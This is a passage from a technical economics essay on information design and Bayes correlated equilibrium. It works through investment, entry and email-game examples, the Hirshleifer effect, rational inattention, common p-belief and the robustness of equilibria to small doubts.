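These differences come entirely from what each firm can infer about the other. The government in this example does not care whether the firms invest together. It correlates their actions, or avoids correlating them, only because this makes the firms more willing to invest.

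For negative ε, the general formula is p_B = x + ε, where x is the payoff from investing in the good state (0.55 here). It holds only if the penalty is at least x − ½, which is 0.05 here. Oyama gives this condition correctly, but Bergemann and Morris reverse it and print the formula for penalties no larger than x − ½. At ε = −0.03, the formula would have each firm invest in 52% of bad states, with the two never investing together. Those probabilities add up to 104%, leaving −4% for the case in which neither invests. When the penalty is smaller than x − ½, both firms must sometimes invest in the same bad state, and the solution is p_B = x/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.519 at ε = −0.03.

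With two firms, the no-information and complete-information benchmarks again miss most of the range. They give averages of 0 and 1 investors, but the average can reach 1.72 when ε = 0.1 and 1.45 when ε = −0.1. The 1.72 figure depends on which equilibrium the firms play. After the public signal to invest, each firm would lose money by investing alone, so both staying out is also an equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that a designer can always safely consider only obedient recommendations if and only if she assumes that the players will choose her preferred equilibrium.

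The best signal also depends on the goal. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the government wants at least one firm to invest in every state. Under the public signal, nobody invests in 28% of bad states. The government can avoid this with private signals, by picking one of the two firms at random in each bad state and telling only that firm to invest. A firm told to invest believes the state is good with probability two thirds and expects to earn ⅔ × 0.65 − ⅓ × 1 = 0.1, so it invests. But each firm then invests in only half of the bad states, compared with 72% under the public signal. No information structure produces both the highest possible total investment and the highest probability of at least one investor, so an analyst who reports both should not present them as a single scenario.

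### Real designers and imaginary ones

Bergemann and Morris distinguish between a literal and a metaphorical use of information design. In the literal case, somebody actually chooses what the players will learn. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) gives the example of a regulator who designs a stress test for a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves money in the bank gains y if it is solvent and loses 1 if it is insolvent, while a depositor who withdraws neither gains nor loses.

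This problem has the same structure as the investment problem. When y = 0.9, the depositor always withdraws with no information and withdraws half the time with complete information. If only one in ten insolvent banks fails the test, and every solvent bank passes, the depositor withdraws 5% of the time. An analyst who knew only the predictions for no information and complete information would have put the risk of a withdrawal between 50% and 100%.

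The regulator can achieve this only by committing to the test in advance. If it could see the results before deciding what to announce, it would be tempted to pass every bank. Depositors would expect this, ignore the announcement and all withdraw. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings in which commitment is realistic. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, and a school can adopt coarse grades before it knows how its students will do. Where commitment is not realistic, the calculation still gives an upper limit on what the sender could gain from any form of communication.

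A designer with good intentions may still hide information. Full disclosure is always best with a single player whose interests the designer shares, but it may not be with two firms. Bergemann and Morris suppose that each firm benefits when the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. Neither firm considers the other's benefit when it decides. If that benefit is large, a government that cares only about the firms' total profits will partly conceal whether the state is good or bad, so that the firms invest more.

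In the metaphorical case, nobody chooses the information. The analyst finds the highest and lowest values that a quantity of interest could take by asking what information a designer would give the players to maximise it, and then to minimise it. Bergemann and Morris compare this to Myerson and Satterthwaite's work on bargaining, which derived the best possible rules for trade between a buyer and a seller to find the most that any kind of bargaining could achieve, even though nobody could impose those rules.

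Someone advising a regulator needs to ask whether the regulator can keep its commitment and design a test that precise. An analyst looking for bounds can ignore both questions, since the players' information may have come from anywhere. But the bounds may be too wide to be useful, because they allow for information that nobody in the market is likely to have. Evidence that the players already have certain signals would narrow the bounds.

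### What the theorem assumes

The bounds apply to Bayesian players, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose whatever maximises their expected payoff. The bounds need not hold for other players. For example, if the government always issued a favourable report, a firm that took every such report at face value would invest 100% of the time, above the bounds' maximum of 77.5%.

The theorem as stated also applies only to games where everyone acts once, at the same time. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends it to games with several stages. Players in these games may learn about one another's earlier moves as well as the state, so the mediator makes new recommendations at every stage.

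Finally, the players must still have a common prior, and the analyst must know it. The bounds can be quite sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the state is good half the time, but the single firm starts with a belief of 0.6 that it is good. The firm still would not invest without further information. However, it would now obey a recommendation to invest that came in every good state and in 82.5% of bad ones, so it could end up investing 91% of the time. If it started at 0.4, it could invest at most 68% of the time. Hu and Ferguson (2026) allow for differing priors among drivers who receive route recommendations. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, they require obedience to hold for every belief within a set distance of the planner's own.

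## Narrowing the range with what players are known to know

The range of 0 to 77.5% for the single firm's investment allows for a firm that knows nothing about demand beyond the prior. Often the analyst can rule that out, for example because the firm's accounts show that it bought a market survey. Bergemann and Morris's theorem also covers this case. The analyst specifies the signals that the players are known to have, and the BCE are then the outcomes that can arise when players have those signals and possibly others.

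Only obedience changes. A player now knows a signal tᵢ as well as the recommendation, so the player must be willing to follow the recommendation after every signal. Let σ(a | t, θ) be the probability that the mediator recommends the actions a when the signals are t and the state is θ. Then for every player i, signal tᵢ, action aᵢ and alternative aᵢ′,

Σ ψ(θ) π(t | θ) σ(a | t, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

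where the sum runs over the states and the other players' signals and actions. Adding these inequalities over player i's signals gives back the old obedience condition. Every outcome that passes the new test therefore passes the old one, and the range can only shrink.

### A firm that has read a survey

The firm earns x if it invests in the good state and loses 1 if it invests in the bad one. Suppose it has a survey that gives the signal g or b and is right with probability q in either state. The states are equally likely, so the firm assigns probability q to the good state after g and 1 − q after b. Let p_Gg be the probability that the firm invests when the state is good and the signal is g, and define p_Gb, p_Bg and p_Bb in the same way.

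If the survey is accurate enough, the firm would invest after g and stay out after b. Further information can then change its behaviour only by persuading it to stay out after g or to invest after b. It obeys such recommendations if

q(1 − p_Gg)x ≤ (1 − q)(1 − p_Bg) and q p_Bb ≤ (1 − q) p_Gb x.

In the left-hand condition, the profits the firm gives up by staying out must not exceed the losses it avoids. In the right-hand one, the losses from investing must not exceed the profits. Dividing both by x and adding them gives a condition on the overall probabilities of investment in each state, p_G = q p_Gg + (1 − q)p_Gb and p_B = (1 − q)p_Bg + q p_Bb:

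p_G ≥ q − (1 − q)/x + p_B/x.

Since p_B cannot be negative, the firm must invest in at least a share q − (1 − q)/x of good states. Bergemann and Morris give this bound in their survey. Since p_G cannot exceed one, the same inequality implies that the firm can invest in at most a share (1 − q)(1 + x) of bad states. For x = 0.55 the limits are as follows.

| Accuracy of the survey | Least investment in good states | Most investment in bad states | Range of total investment |
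|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no survey) | 0 | 0.55 | 0% to 78% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 | 0% to 78% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 8% to 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 22% to 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 36% to 58% |
| 1 (complete information) | 1 | 0 | 50% |

In 100 good states and 100 bad ones, a survey that is right eight times in ten gives the firm a favourable result in 80 of the good states and 20 of the bad ones. Suppose the firm then hears discouraging news in all 20 of those bad states and in 36 of the 80 good ones. When it hears this news, its confidence that the state is good falls to 36/56, or about 0.64, just low enough to stop it from investing. It therefore invests only in the remaining 44 good states. If the discouraging news came in many more good states, the firm would invest despite it.

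A firm with only this survey would invest in exactly 80% of good states and 20% of bad ones. The bounds are much wider because the analyst assumes that the firm has the survey but may know more.

### Why a weak survey changes nothing

For a survey that is right six times in ten, the formula gives 0.6 − 0.4/0.55 = −0.13, which imposes no restriction. The firm needs a confidence of 1/(1 + x), or 0.645, to invest. Even a favourable survey result leaves it below that level, so the survey alone never changes what the firm does.

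The upper limit stays at 0.55 because a higher limit after a favourable survey result (g) offsets a lower one after an unfavourable result (b). Extra information can induce the firm to invest in at most 36.7% of bad states after b, but up to 82.5% after g. In the bad state the firm sees b six times in ten and g four times in ten, so the average is 0.6 × 0.367 + 0.4 × 0.825 = 0.55, the same as with no survey. Once the survey's accuracy passes 0.645, the firm can be induced to invest in every bad state after g. The limit after g then cannot rise further to offset the falling limit after b, so the overall limit falls.

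These limits can be reached only if the extra information depends on what the survey found. Bergemann and Morris point out in their note on bank runs that a regulator may be able to arrange this if the players' initial information comes from newspapers and public reports. If the regulator had to ask depositors what they knew, it could achieve strictly fewer outcomes. An analyst who wants bounds should still allow for the dependence, because a firm with a bad survey may well investigate further than a firm with a good one.

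The same weak survey can matter to a firm that earns 0.9 from investing in the good state. This firm would need a confidence of only 0.526 to invest. With a survey that is right six times in ten, it would have to invest in at least 16% of good states.

### When one player knows more than another

Surveys that differ only in accuracy are easy to rank. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed which other signals can be ranked. One signal is more informative than another if somebody who has it could produce the other by adding noise. For instance, a firm can turn a survey that is right eight times in ten into one that is right seven times in ten by randomly reversing its result one time in six. By Blackwell's theorem, a signal is more informative in this sense exactly when it is at least as valuable to a single decision-maker in every decision problem.

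Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Suppose a technical test passes every good project and half the bad ones. The firm that earns 0.55 in the good state makes 0.025 on average with this test and 0.12 with the survey that is right eight times in ten. A firm that earned 5 in the good state would prefer the test. It would invest even after a bad survey result, so the survey would not affect its decision, whereas the test would let it avoid half of the bad projects without rejecting any good ones.

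Bergemann and Morris also show that a more informative initial signal shrinks the set of BCE, or leaves it unchanged, in every decision problem. Conversely, if signal A is not more informative than signal B, then in some decision problem A allows an outcome that B rules out.

With several players, the ranking also has to take account of what each knows about the others. The version that Bergemann and Morris introduced for this purpose is individual sufficiency. Imagine that every player receives a signal from each of two information structures, S¹ and S². S¹ is individually sufficient for S² if there is some way of drawing the two sets of signals together such that, for every player i,

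P(tᵢ² | tᵢ¹, t₋ᵢ¹, θ) = P(tᵢ² | tᵢ¹).

*Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (Han, Kaido and Magnolfi, 2024) states that S¹ is individually sufficient for S² if, once a player has the S¹ signal, the S² signal gives the player no further information about the state or the others' S¹ signals. With one player, the condition reduces to Blackwell's. When there are many players, S¹ is individually sufficient for S² if and only if, in every game, the Bayes correlated equilibria (BCE) under S¹ are a subset of those under S².

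This ordering does not rank two firms that share one survey against two firms with separate surveys of the same accuracy. To imitate the shared survey, each firm with a separate survey would have to use its own result unaltered, since any added noise would make it less accurate. But the two results would then sometimes differ, which cannot happen when the firms share a survey. So an analyst who knows that each firm had a survey that was right eight times in ten must also know whether it was the same survey before setting a minimum for what the firms know.

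The players' combined knowledge is a poor guide to how much the range of outcomes narrows. Suppose each of two firms holds half of a code that reveals the state only when the halves are combined. Neither half alone changes its owner's beliefs about the state or about what the other firm believes, so adding the halves to the minimum information the firms are known to have rules out no outcomes.

### More information can hurt the players

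A single decision-maker can always ignore a signal, so more information never lowers her expected payoff. The investing firm earns 0 on average with no information, 0.12 with the survey that is right eight times in ten, and 0.275 with complete information. In a game, others may react to what a player knows, and she may be unable to promise to ignore it.

The best-known example concerns insurance. Two traders will toss a coin, and the winner will own the only unit of some good. Each trader's utility is the square root of the amount she consumes. If they agree before the toss that the winner will give half to the loser, each consumes half a unit for certain and gets a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71. If they learn the result before they can agree, the winner refuses to share. Each trader then has an equal chance of a utility of 1 or 0, so her expected utility is only 0.5, the same as from consuming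 a quarter of a unit for certain. Each would therefore give up as much as half of her insured share to keep the result secret until they had agreed.

Obedience explains the loss. When neither trader knows the result, both are willing to follow a recommendation to sign. If the analyst assumes they know the result, obedience also requires the winner to be willing to sign after learning that she has won, but she would refuse. This rules out the outcome that both traders preferred beforehand. Raising the minimum that players are assumed to know makes the analyst's prediction more precise, but the predicted outcome may be worse.

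Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Drèze with seeing it first. The paper cites a survey of people from families with a hereditary risk of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% of whom declined a free genetic test. One reason was that they might lose their health insurance.

The announcement does the two traders no harm if they can insure before it. Information can also help people trade. In Hatchondo's own model, traders with different private signals disagree about what an asset is worth, which discourages them from sharing risk. Better information brings their beliefs closer together, and the benefit sometimes outweighs the lost insurance.

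Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, also showed that information can be very valuable to one person but worthless to the group as a whole. In his example, identical people own claims to a future corn harvest, which will be large or small. Some claims pay only if the harvest is large, and others only if it is small. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be large can sell her small-harvest claims, which only she knows are worthless. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and everyone keeps what they had. Public information becomes useful when people can also produce, because they can invest in whatever will pay off given the coming harvest.

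Bergemann and Morris separate two effects of information in games. Information lets players match their actions to the facts, which makes more outcomes possible, but it also adds obedience constraints, which make fewer possible. A calculation of BCE reflects only the second effect, because it already allows for any extra information the players might have. Raising the minimum information that players are assumed to have therefore always narrows the range of outcomes, although more information may raise or lower their payoffs.

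### What costly attention rules out

Assuming a minimum level of knowledge excludes outcomes that require players to know less than that. An analyst may also want to exclude outcomes that require players to know things they would not have bothered to find out. In models of rational inattention, players choose what to learn, and more informative signals cost more. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, work out which outcomes can arise in such models when the analyst does not know the costs.

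When information is costly to acquire, an outcome must satisfy both obedience and a second condition, separation. Separation means that if two recommendations leave a player with different beliefs about the state and the other players' actions, no single action is a best choice under both. Otherwise the player could take that action in both cases and avoid the cost of telling them apart.

Separation rules out the 77.5% maximum for the investing firm with no survey. The firm reaches that maximum only if a recommendation to invest leaves it indifferent between investing and staying out. Staying out would then be a best choice after either recommendation, so the firm would do just as well by always staying out and paying for no information. Separation does not rule out 77%. If the firm hears "invest" in every good state and in 54% of bad ones, it earns 0.005 on average by obeying, so it would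 pay for this information if it cost less than 0.005.

Denti and Ravid prove that, for almost all payoffs, outcomes that satisfy separation come arbitrarily close to every BCE. In one exception, two investors can each fund project A, fund project B or leave their money in the market. They earn something only if they fund the same project. Obedience allows outcomes in which they sometimes both fund the same project and sometimes both stay in the market. Separation forbids this, because an investor whose partner stays in the market loses nothing by funding a project, and so has no reason to pay to learn what the partner will do. If the market made a small loss, obedience alone would exclude these outcomes.

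Denti and Ravid note that "almost all payoffs", as they define it, leaves out auctions and oligopolies, so separation may exclude much more in those important games. An analyst can also get a tighter bound by arguing that information has some minimum cost. If the firm had to pay at least 0.1 for any information, it would do so only if it expected to earn at least that much by using it. It could then invest in at most 35% of bad states and 67.5% of all states.

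Costly attention affects the players' welfare even where it leaves the prediction of behaviour unchanged. With complete information, the investing firm earns 0.275 on average. It keeps all of this if the information was free, but may keep almost nothing if it bought the information.

### Choosing a minimum and defending it

If the minimum that players are assumed to know is set too low, the range is wider than necessary but still contains the true outcome, whereas setting it too high can make the range wrong. For example, if an analyst assumes that a firm read a survey that was right eight times in ten, the lower bound on its investment is 44% of good states. If the firm did not read the survey, it may invest in none. It is therefore sensible to start with the knowledge that is hardest to dispute and add to it step by step.

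The first assumption to consider is usually that players know their own payoffs. In the entry game, a firm that knows its own payoff and would make a profit even against a rival always enters. This raises the minimum share of markets with two firms from zero to 1/16. The assumption is easier to defend for a firm's rent and wages than for the demand it will face. If only part of the payoff is certain to be known, the analyst can assume that players know at least that part.

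An analyst who uses public records should check that each record was available before the players acted and that they had a reason to read it. To treat a record as a public signal, the analyst also has to argue that each player knew the others had read it. A census that every retailer uses probably qualifies, but a planning application filed in one town hall may not.

Rivals' past actions can reveal something about their payoffs, but the analyst must be careful not to infer too much. Suppose a firm in the entry game sees that its rival entered a similar market last year with the same payoff. A firm that knows its payoff is negative never enters, so the rival's payoff must be at least zero. Under the own-payoff benchmark, only firms with a payoff of at least 1/5 enter. The analyst can use this higher bound only if the rival had exactly the information the benchmark assumes, which the analyst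 does not know.

A much stronger assumption is that players see their rivals' current actions and can still change their own. Koh's equilibrium, as Han and colleagues describe it, requires that nobody wants to switch after seeing what the others did. In the entry game where firms know their own payoffs, two firms would then both stay only if each made a profit against the other. The share of markets with two firms would be exactly 1/16, whereas assuming only that firms know their own payoffs also allows a share of 4/25. Like complete information, this assumption suits a settled market better than a new one.

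The analyst should recompute the range after each addition. If the range does not change, as with the weak survey, the analyst does not need to defend the addition. If the range shrinks a lot, the analyst should report it both with and without the addition, so that readers can judge how much of the prediction depends on that assumption.

Data can sometimes show that the assumed minimum of what players know is too high. In the entry game under own-payoff information, firm 1 is alone in 24% of markets. If both firms had complete information, that share would be at least 25%, whatever loss between 0 and 1 a firm suffers from having a rival. With enough data, an analyst could therefore reject complete information without knowing the size of that loss. However, the analyst has to check every outcome. If having a rival reduces firm 1's payoff by only 0.2 but firm 2's by 0.8, firm 1 is alone in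 32% of markets under own-payoff information, which is above the 25% floor, and the violation appears only in firm 2's share, which is 17% and subject to the same floor.

Han and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to 1,810 American airline routes with a major carrier's hub at one end or both. They tested whether, at a minimum, the hub airline knew every airline's payoffs and each competitor knew its own. They rejected this minimum for 7 of 16 types of market, six of them large. (Their introduction gives 2 for the stricter of their two corrections for multiple testing, but the p-values in their results support 7 under both.) They think the most likely explanation is that hub airlines know less about their competitors than this minimum. The test also relies on their model of payoffs, which groups all the airlines on a route into three players, so a mistake in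 the model could also produce a rejection.

An analyst with several candidate minimums for what the players know, each stronger than the next, can test the strongest at the 5% level and move to the next only after a rejection. Han and colleagues show that, in large samples, the chance of rejecting any true minimum is at most 5%, with no further correction. If one minimum is true, all the weaker ones are true too, so the analyst can reach them only by first rejecting the strongest true one. Testing stops at a minimum that the data have failed to reject, so the analyst still needs independent reasons to believe that the players knew that much.

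## Checking for small doubts and multiple equilibria

An analyst with good evidence that the players know the payoffs will usually assume complete information. Real players are at best nearly sure of the payoffs, and nearly sure that the others are sure. Even a doubt that very few players hold can change how all of them play, and so reverse a prediction. Small doubts can also eliminate some of a game's equilibria. This matters when BCE is used to choose what players will learn, because a designer who relies on the linear program's maximum is assuming that the players will settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best.

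### The email game

The classic example is from Rubinstein (1989), *The Electronic Mail Game*. The numbers here come mostly from a version in Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. Two players decide simultaneously whether to attack. Their payoffs depend on a state θ, which is 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. Each player gets θ if both attack, θ − 1 for attacking alone, and 0 for not attacking.

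If θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, it is an equilibrium for both players to attack and also for both to hold back. A player who thinks the other will attack with probability p expects 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6 from attacking, so she will attack only if p is at least 0.6. If θ = −0.4, a player who attacks loses whatever the other does.

Only player 1 observes θ. If θ is 0.4, her computer automatically emails player 2's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until the network loses one. Weinstein and Yildiz let the network lose half of all messages. Suppose instead that it loses one in a thousand, so the average exchange runs to a thousand messages. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent and received, then chooses an action.

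1. If player 1 sees that θ = −0.4, she holds back.
2. If player 2 has received nothing, either θ is −0.4 or the network lost the first message. The first explanation is a thousand times likelier, so he expects player 1 to hold back, and he holds back too.
3. Suppose player 1 knows that θ = 0.4 but has had no reply. The network lost either her message (probability 0.001) or the reply to it (0.999 × 0.001). The first is slightly likelier, and in that case player 2 has received nothing and holds back. She therefore thinks he will attack with probability at most 0.4997. She needs 0.6, so she holds back.
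4. Suppose player 2 has received one message, replied, and heard no more. The network lost either his reply or player 1's answer to it. Again the first is slightly likelier, and in that case player 1 is in the position of step 3 and holds back. So he holds back.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. After a thousand messages, both players know that θ = 0.4, both know that both know it, and so on through hundreds of levels, yet neither attacks. If θ = 0.4 had been common knowledge, they could have attacked together and earned 0.4 each.

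The result depends on how risky the attack is. If the good state were 0.6 instead of 0.4, a player would need to think it only 40% likely that the other attacks. At step 3, player 1 could think it 49.97% likely that player 2 would attack, so she could attack too, and the argument would stop there.

### How a 1% doubt spreads

In their survey, Bergemann and Morris work through an example in which a doubt forces players to coordinate, rather than stopping them as it does in the email game. Two firms each earn x if both invest. A firm that invests alone loses 1, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. With a small probability d, however, firm 1 has a special reason to invest, such as a subsidy, and earns x from investing whatever firm 2 does. Firm 1 always knows whether it has the subsidy.

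Let d be 1% and x be 0.5. A firm without a subsidy then invests only if it thinks the probability that the other will invest is at least 1/(1 + x), or two thirds. Suppose the firms' signals divide the possibilities into numbered cases, each 0.49 times as likely as the one before, plus a final case with the remaining probability.

| Case | Probability | Firm 1 has the subsidy | Cases firm 1 thinks possible | Cases firm 2 thinks possible |
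|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | yes | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0.49% | no | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.24% | no | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 0.12% | no | 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| … | … | no | … | … |
| final | 98.04% | no | final | final |

In case 1, firm 1 invests because of the subsidy. Firm 2 cannot tell case 1 from case 2, but gives case 1 a probability of 1/1.49, or 67.1%. That is just over two thirds, so firm 2 invests in both cases. In case 2, firm 1 has no subsidy and cannot tell whether it is in case 2 or 3. It gives case 2, where firm 2 invests, a probability of 67.1%, so it invests in both. For the same reason, firm 2 invests in cases 3 and 4, firm 1 invests in cases 4 and 5, and so on through all the numbered cases. The firms can both stay out only in the final case, where it is common knowledge that there is no subsidy.

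In general, let each case be r times as likely as the one before, so that case n has probability d rⁿ⁻¹. (Bergemann and Morris print the exponent as n. The probability of case 1 would then be dr, when it has to be d.) A firm that cannot tell two neighbouring cases apart gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + r). It invests if this exceeds 1/(1 + x), which means that r must be below x. The numbered cases have a total probability of

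d + dr + dr² + … = d/(1 − r),

which comes as close as one likes to d/(1 − x) as r approaches x. With d = 1% and x = 0.5 the limit is 2%. Firm 1 has a subsidy in only half of that 2%. In a quarter of it, both firms know that there is no subsidy and invest anyway.

The limit rises quickly with x. A 1% chance of a subsidy can force both firms to invest 5% of the time if x = 0.8, and 10% of the time if x = 0.9. When x exceeds 1, the cases need not become less likely, and a hundred cases of 1% each are enough to make both firms invest with probability 1, although firm 1 has a subsidy only 1% of the time. Each firm gives at least even odds to the neighbouring case in which the other is already sure to invest, and this is enough to make it invest because the possible gain exceeds the possible loss.

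An analyst who assumed complete information and ignored the 1% would find two equilibria in each of these games and no reason in the payoffs to rule either out.

### Common p-belief and robust equilibria

To find out when doubts can spread like this, theorists use common p-belief, a weaker version of common knowledge that Monderer and Samet introduced in 1989. An event is common p-belief if every player gives it a probability of at least p, every player gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the email game with one message in a thousand lost, θ = 0.4 is never even common ½-belief, because however many messages such a belief would require, a player who has seen exactly that many thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other has seen fewer.

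In the investment game, a firm without a subsidy is willing to stay out if it thinks the other will stay out with probability at least x/(1 + x). Both can therefore stay out wherever it is common p-belief that firm 1 has no subsidy, with p = x/(1 + x). When x is less than 1, this p is below ½. (Bergemann and Morris print that it is above ½.) The direction matters because of a theorem in Kajii and Morris (1997), *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*. Suppose each of two players knows that their own payoffs are the usual ones, except with total probability d. If p is below ½, then the usual payoffs are common p-belief with probability at least

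1 − d(1 − p)/(1 − 2p),

whatever signals the players receive. Putting in p = x/(1 + x) gives 1 − d/(1 − x). So no information structure can force investment more often than the chain of cases does. If p is ½ or more there is no such bound, and the players may never reach common p-belief however small d is.

Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium of a complete-information game robust if every game in which the payoffs are almost always the same as in the original has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same behaviour. Their main test uses, for each player, the lowest probability pᵢ such that the player's equilibrium action is a best choice whenever they think the others will play their equilibrium actions with at least probability pᵢ. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. In the email game, the probabilities are 0.4 each for holding back, which add up to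 0.8, and 0.6 each for attacking, which add up to 1.2, so holding back is the robust equilibrium. In the investment game, staying out is robust if x is below 1, and investing is robust if x is above 1.

In almost all games with two players and two actions each, exactly one equilibrium is robust. If the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, the robust one is the equilibrium Harsanyi and Selten called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. The test is much harder to pass with more players. With ten identical players, for example, each must still prefer the equilibrium action when the chance that all the others play it is slightly below one tenth.

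Small doubts can change behaviour even in a game with only one equilibrium. Kajii and Morris give an example with three players who each choose heads, tails or a safe action worth ¼. Each wants to differ from one other player: player 1 from player 3, player 3 from player 2, and player 2 from player 1. Choosing heads or tails earns 1 if that player chooses the opposite side, −1 if that player chooses the same side, and 0 if that player plays safe. In the only equilibrium all three play safe, and each would strictly lose by deviating. But suppose there is a tiny chance that player 3 is certain to play heads. If player 1 thinks this is two thirds likely, tails earns at least ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ on average, more than the ¼ from playing safe. A player 2 who thinks it two thirds likely that player 1 is in this position plays heads, and so on round the circle. Kajii and Morris construct signals under which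 nobody ever plays safe, however small the initial chance.

If a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust to small doubts about payoffs. A modeller can check whether there is only one by running the linear program for BCE with a single state. Kajii and Morris also prove that when the chance of unusual payoffs is small, whatever the players do is close to some correlated equilibrium of the original game. Rare doubts about payoffs are therefore a risk mainly for an analyst who picks one correlated equilibrium instead of reporting the whole range.

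The bound on common p-belief needs a common prior. If the players' priors differ enough, both can think the payoffs are 99% likely to be the usual ones, yet it is never common p-belief that they are, even for a very small p.

### Global games and the structure theorem

Carlsson and van Damme used small doubts to select an equilibrium. In their 1993 example, as Weinstein and Yildiz present it, the payoffs are those of the email game, but θ can take any value in a range that extends below 0 and above 1. Each player observes θ with a small error of their own. Economists now call such models global games.

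A player whose signal is clearly below 0 holds back, because attacking would lose money even if the other player attacked too. A player whose signal is just above 0 thinks the other's signal is about equally likely to be higher or lower than her own. She therefore expects the other to hold back about half the time or more, so attacking would earn her at most about −½, and she holds back too. The same reasoning rules out attacking at successively higher signals up to ½, where attacking breaks even against an opponent who attacks half the time. A matching argument starts from signals above 1, where attacking is always best, and rules out holding back at successively lower signals down to ½. Players therefore hold back when their signals are below ½ and attack when they are above it, however small the errors.

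This gives a modeller one prediction instead of two equilibria, and the prediction changes sensibly with the payoffs. It agrees with Kajii and Morris's test, since holding back is risk-dominant exactly when θ is below ½. But it also means that players who face θ = 0.4 hold back, even though both would be better off if both attacked.

But the selection depends on the kind of doubt. Weinstein and Yildiz cite a variant by Morris and Shin in which the players also see a public signal. This signal is much less informative about θ than their private signals, but it is a better guide to what the other player will do. If the public signal is bad enough, players hold back even when θ is close to 1, and if it is good enough, they attack even when θ is close to 0. This remains true as the errors in both kinds of signal shrink to zero.

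The structure theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz shows that such freedom is general. It concerns rationalizable actions, those that survive when one repeatedly deletes every action that could not be a best choice against the others' remaining actions. The theorem assumes that for each action there is some possible state in which that action is best whatever the others do. Under this assumption, if an action is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many signals, there are other beliefs arbitrarily close to the player's own for which it is the only rationalizable action. It remains the only one after any further change in beliefs that is small enough. Two sets of beliefs are close if they nearly agree about the state, about the others' beliefs about the state, and so on up to some high but finite order.

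Suppose it is common knowledge in the entry game that each firm would make a profit if it entered alone but a loss if both entered. Entering and staying out are then both rationalizable for each firm. The theorem implies that, under some beliefs almost indistinguishable from complete information, entering is the only rationalizable choice for both firms, even though they never both enter in an equilibrium without randomising under complete information. A modeller who surveyed managers about the first twenty orders of their beliefs, with only slight errors, could not rule this out. Assuming equilibrium, or using any other rule to choose among rationalizable outcomes, adds no robust predictions.

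Kajii and Morris reach a milder conclusion because they measure closeness differently. They require the unusual payoffs to be unlikely before anyone receives a signal, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz look only at what players believe afterwards. In a second version of Weinstein and Yildiz's email game, θ is either 0.4 or 1.2, and at 1.2 attacking is best whatever the other player does. The network loses half the messages, so a player who hears nothing further thinks it two thirds likely that the other is one step nearer to the player who is sure to attack, and everyone attacks. But θ = 1.2 has a prior probability of one half. If that probability were 1%, Kajii and Morris's bound implies that no signals could force an attack more than 3% of the time.

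The choice between the two standards depends on the application. If the players' situation has arisen many times, as with bidders in a weekly auction, the frequencies of past payoffs are evidence about the prior, and Kajii and Morris's standard makes sense. Weinstein and Yildiz have in mind situations with no such history, where the prior is only a way to describe what the players now believe.

### Are such beliefs plausible?

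These arguments need long chains of signals in which each signal leaves a player in real doubt about which neighbouring signal the other has. Kajii and Morris show that every equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by deviating is robust if the number of possible cases has a fixed limit, or if the players' signals are independent. Independence holds in the entry game under own-payoff information. With a fixed limit, the doubt still has to be small relative to one over the number of cases. If there are a hundred cases, a doubt of about 1% can be enough to overturn an equilibrium.

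The way the players communicate matters more than how many levels of knowledge they reach. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs the two players symmetrically, and they can coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action if messages seldom fail. With the payoffs used above, suppose the mediator writes to both players when θ = 0.4, and each message independently has a one in a thousand chance of being lost. A player who receives the message thinks it 99.9% likely that the other did too, so both can attack even though neither is certain that the other knows θ. In Rubinstein's game, players hold back even when they know far more about each other's knowledge. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result survives more realistic timing of the messages and the addition of more players.

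Another reply is to question the assumption that any action could be best in some state. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that in many settings this assumption makes the test of robustness needlessly demanding, since it amounts to dropping everything the players commonly know about payoffs. If the law forbade subsidies and everybody knew that everybody knew it, the chain in the investment game could not start. The modeller would have to defend the claim that the players know this, but that is easier than defending a claim about the twentieth order of belief.

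The players must also carry out the reasoning and expect one another to do so. Ten rounds of elimination rule out attacking at only the ten lowest positions in the email exchange. A player who has seen five hundred messages and doubts that the other player reasons much beyond ten rounds may well attack. Experiments are needed to find out how far people reason.

A practical check starts from one specific doubt. The modeller asks who might have an unusual reason to act, how likely that is, and whether others could mistake an ordinary case for the unusual one. If the doubt is 1% and x is 0.5, it can change behaviour at most 2% of the time, and the modeller may ignore it. If x is 0.95, the same doubt could change behaviour 20% of the time.

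### When two information structures are close

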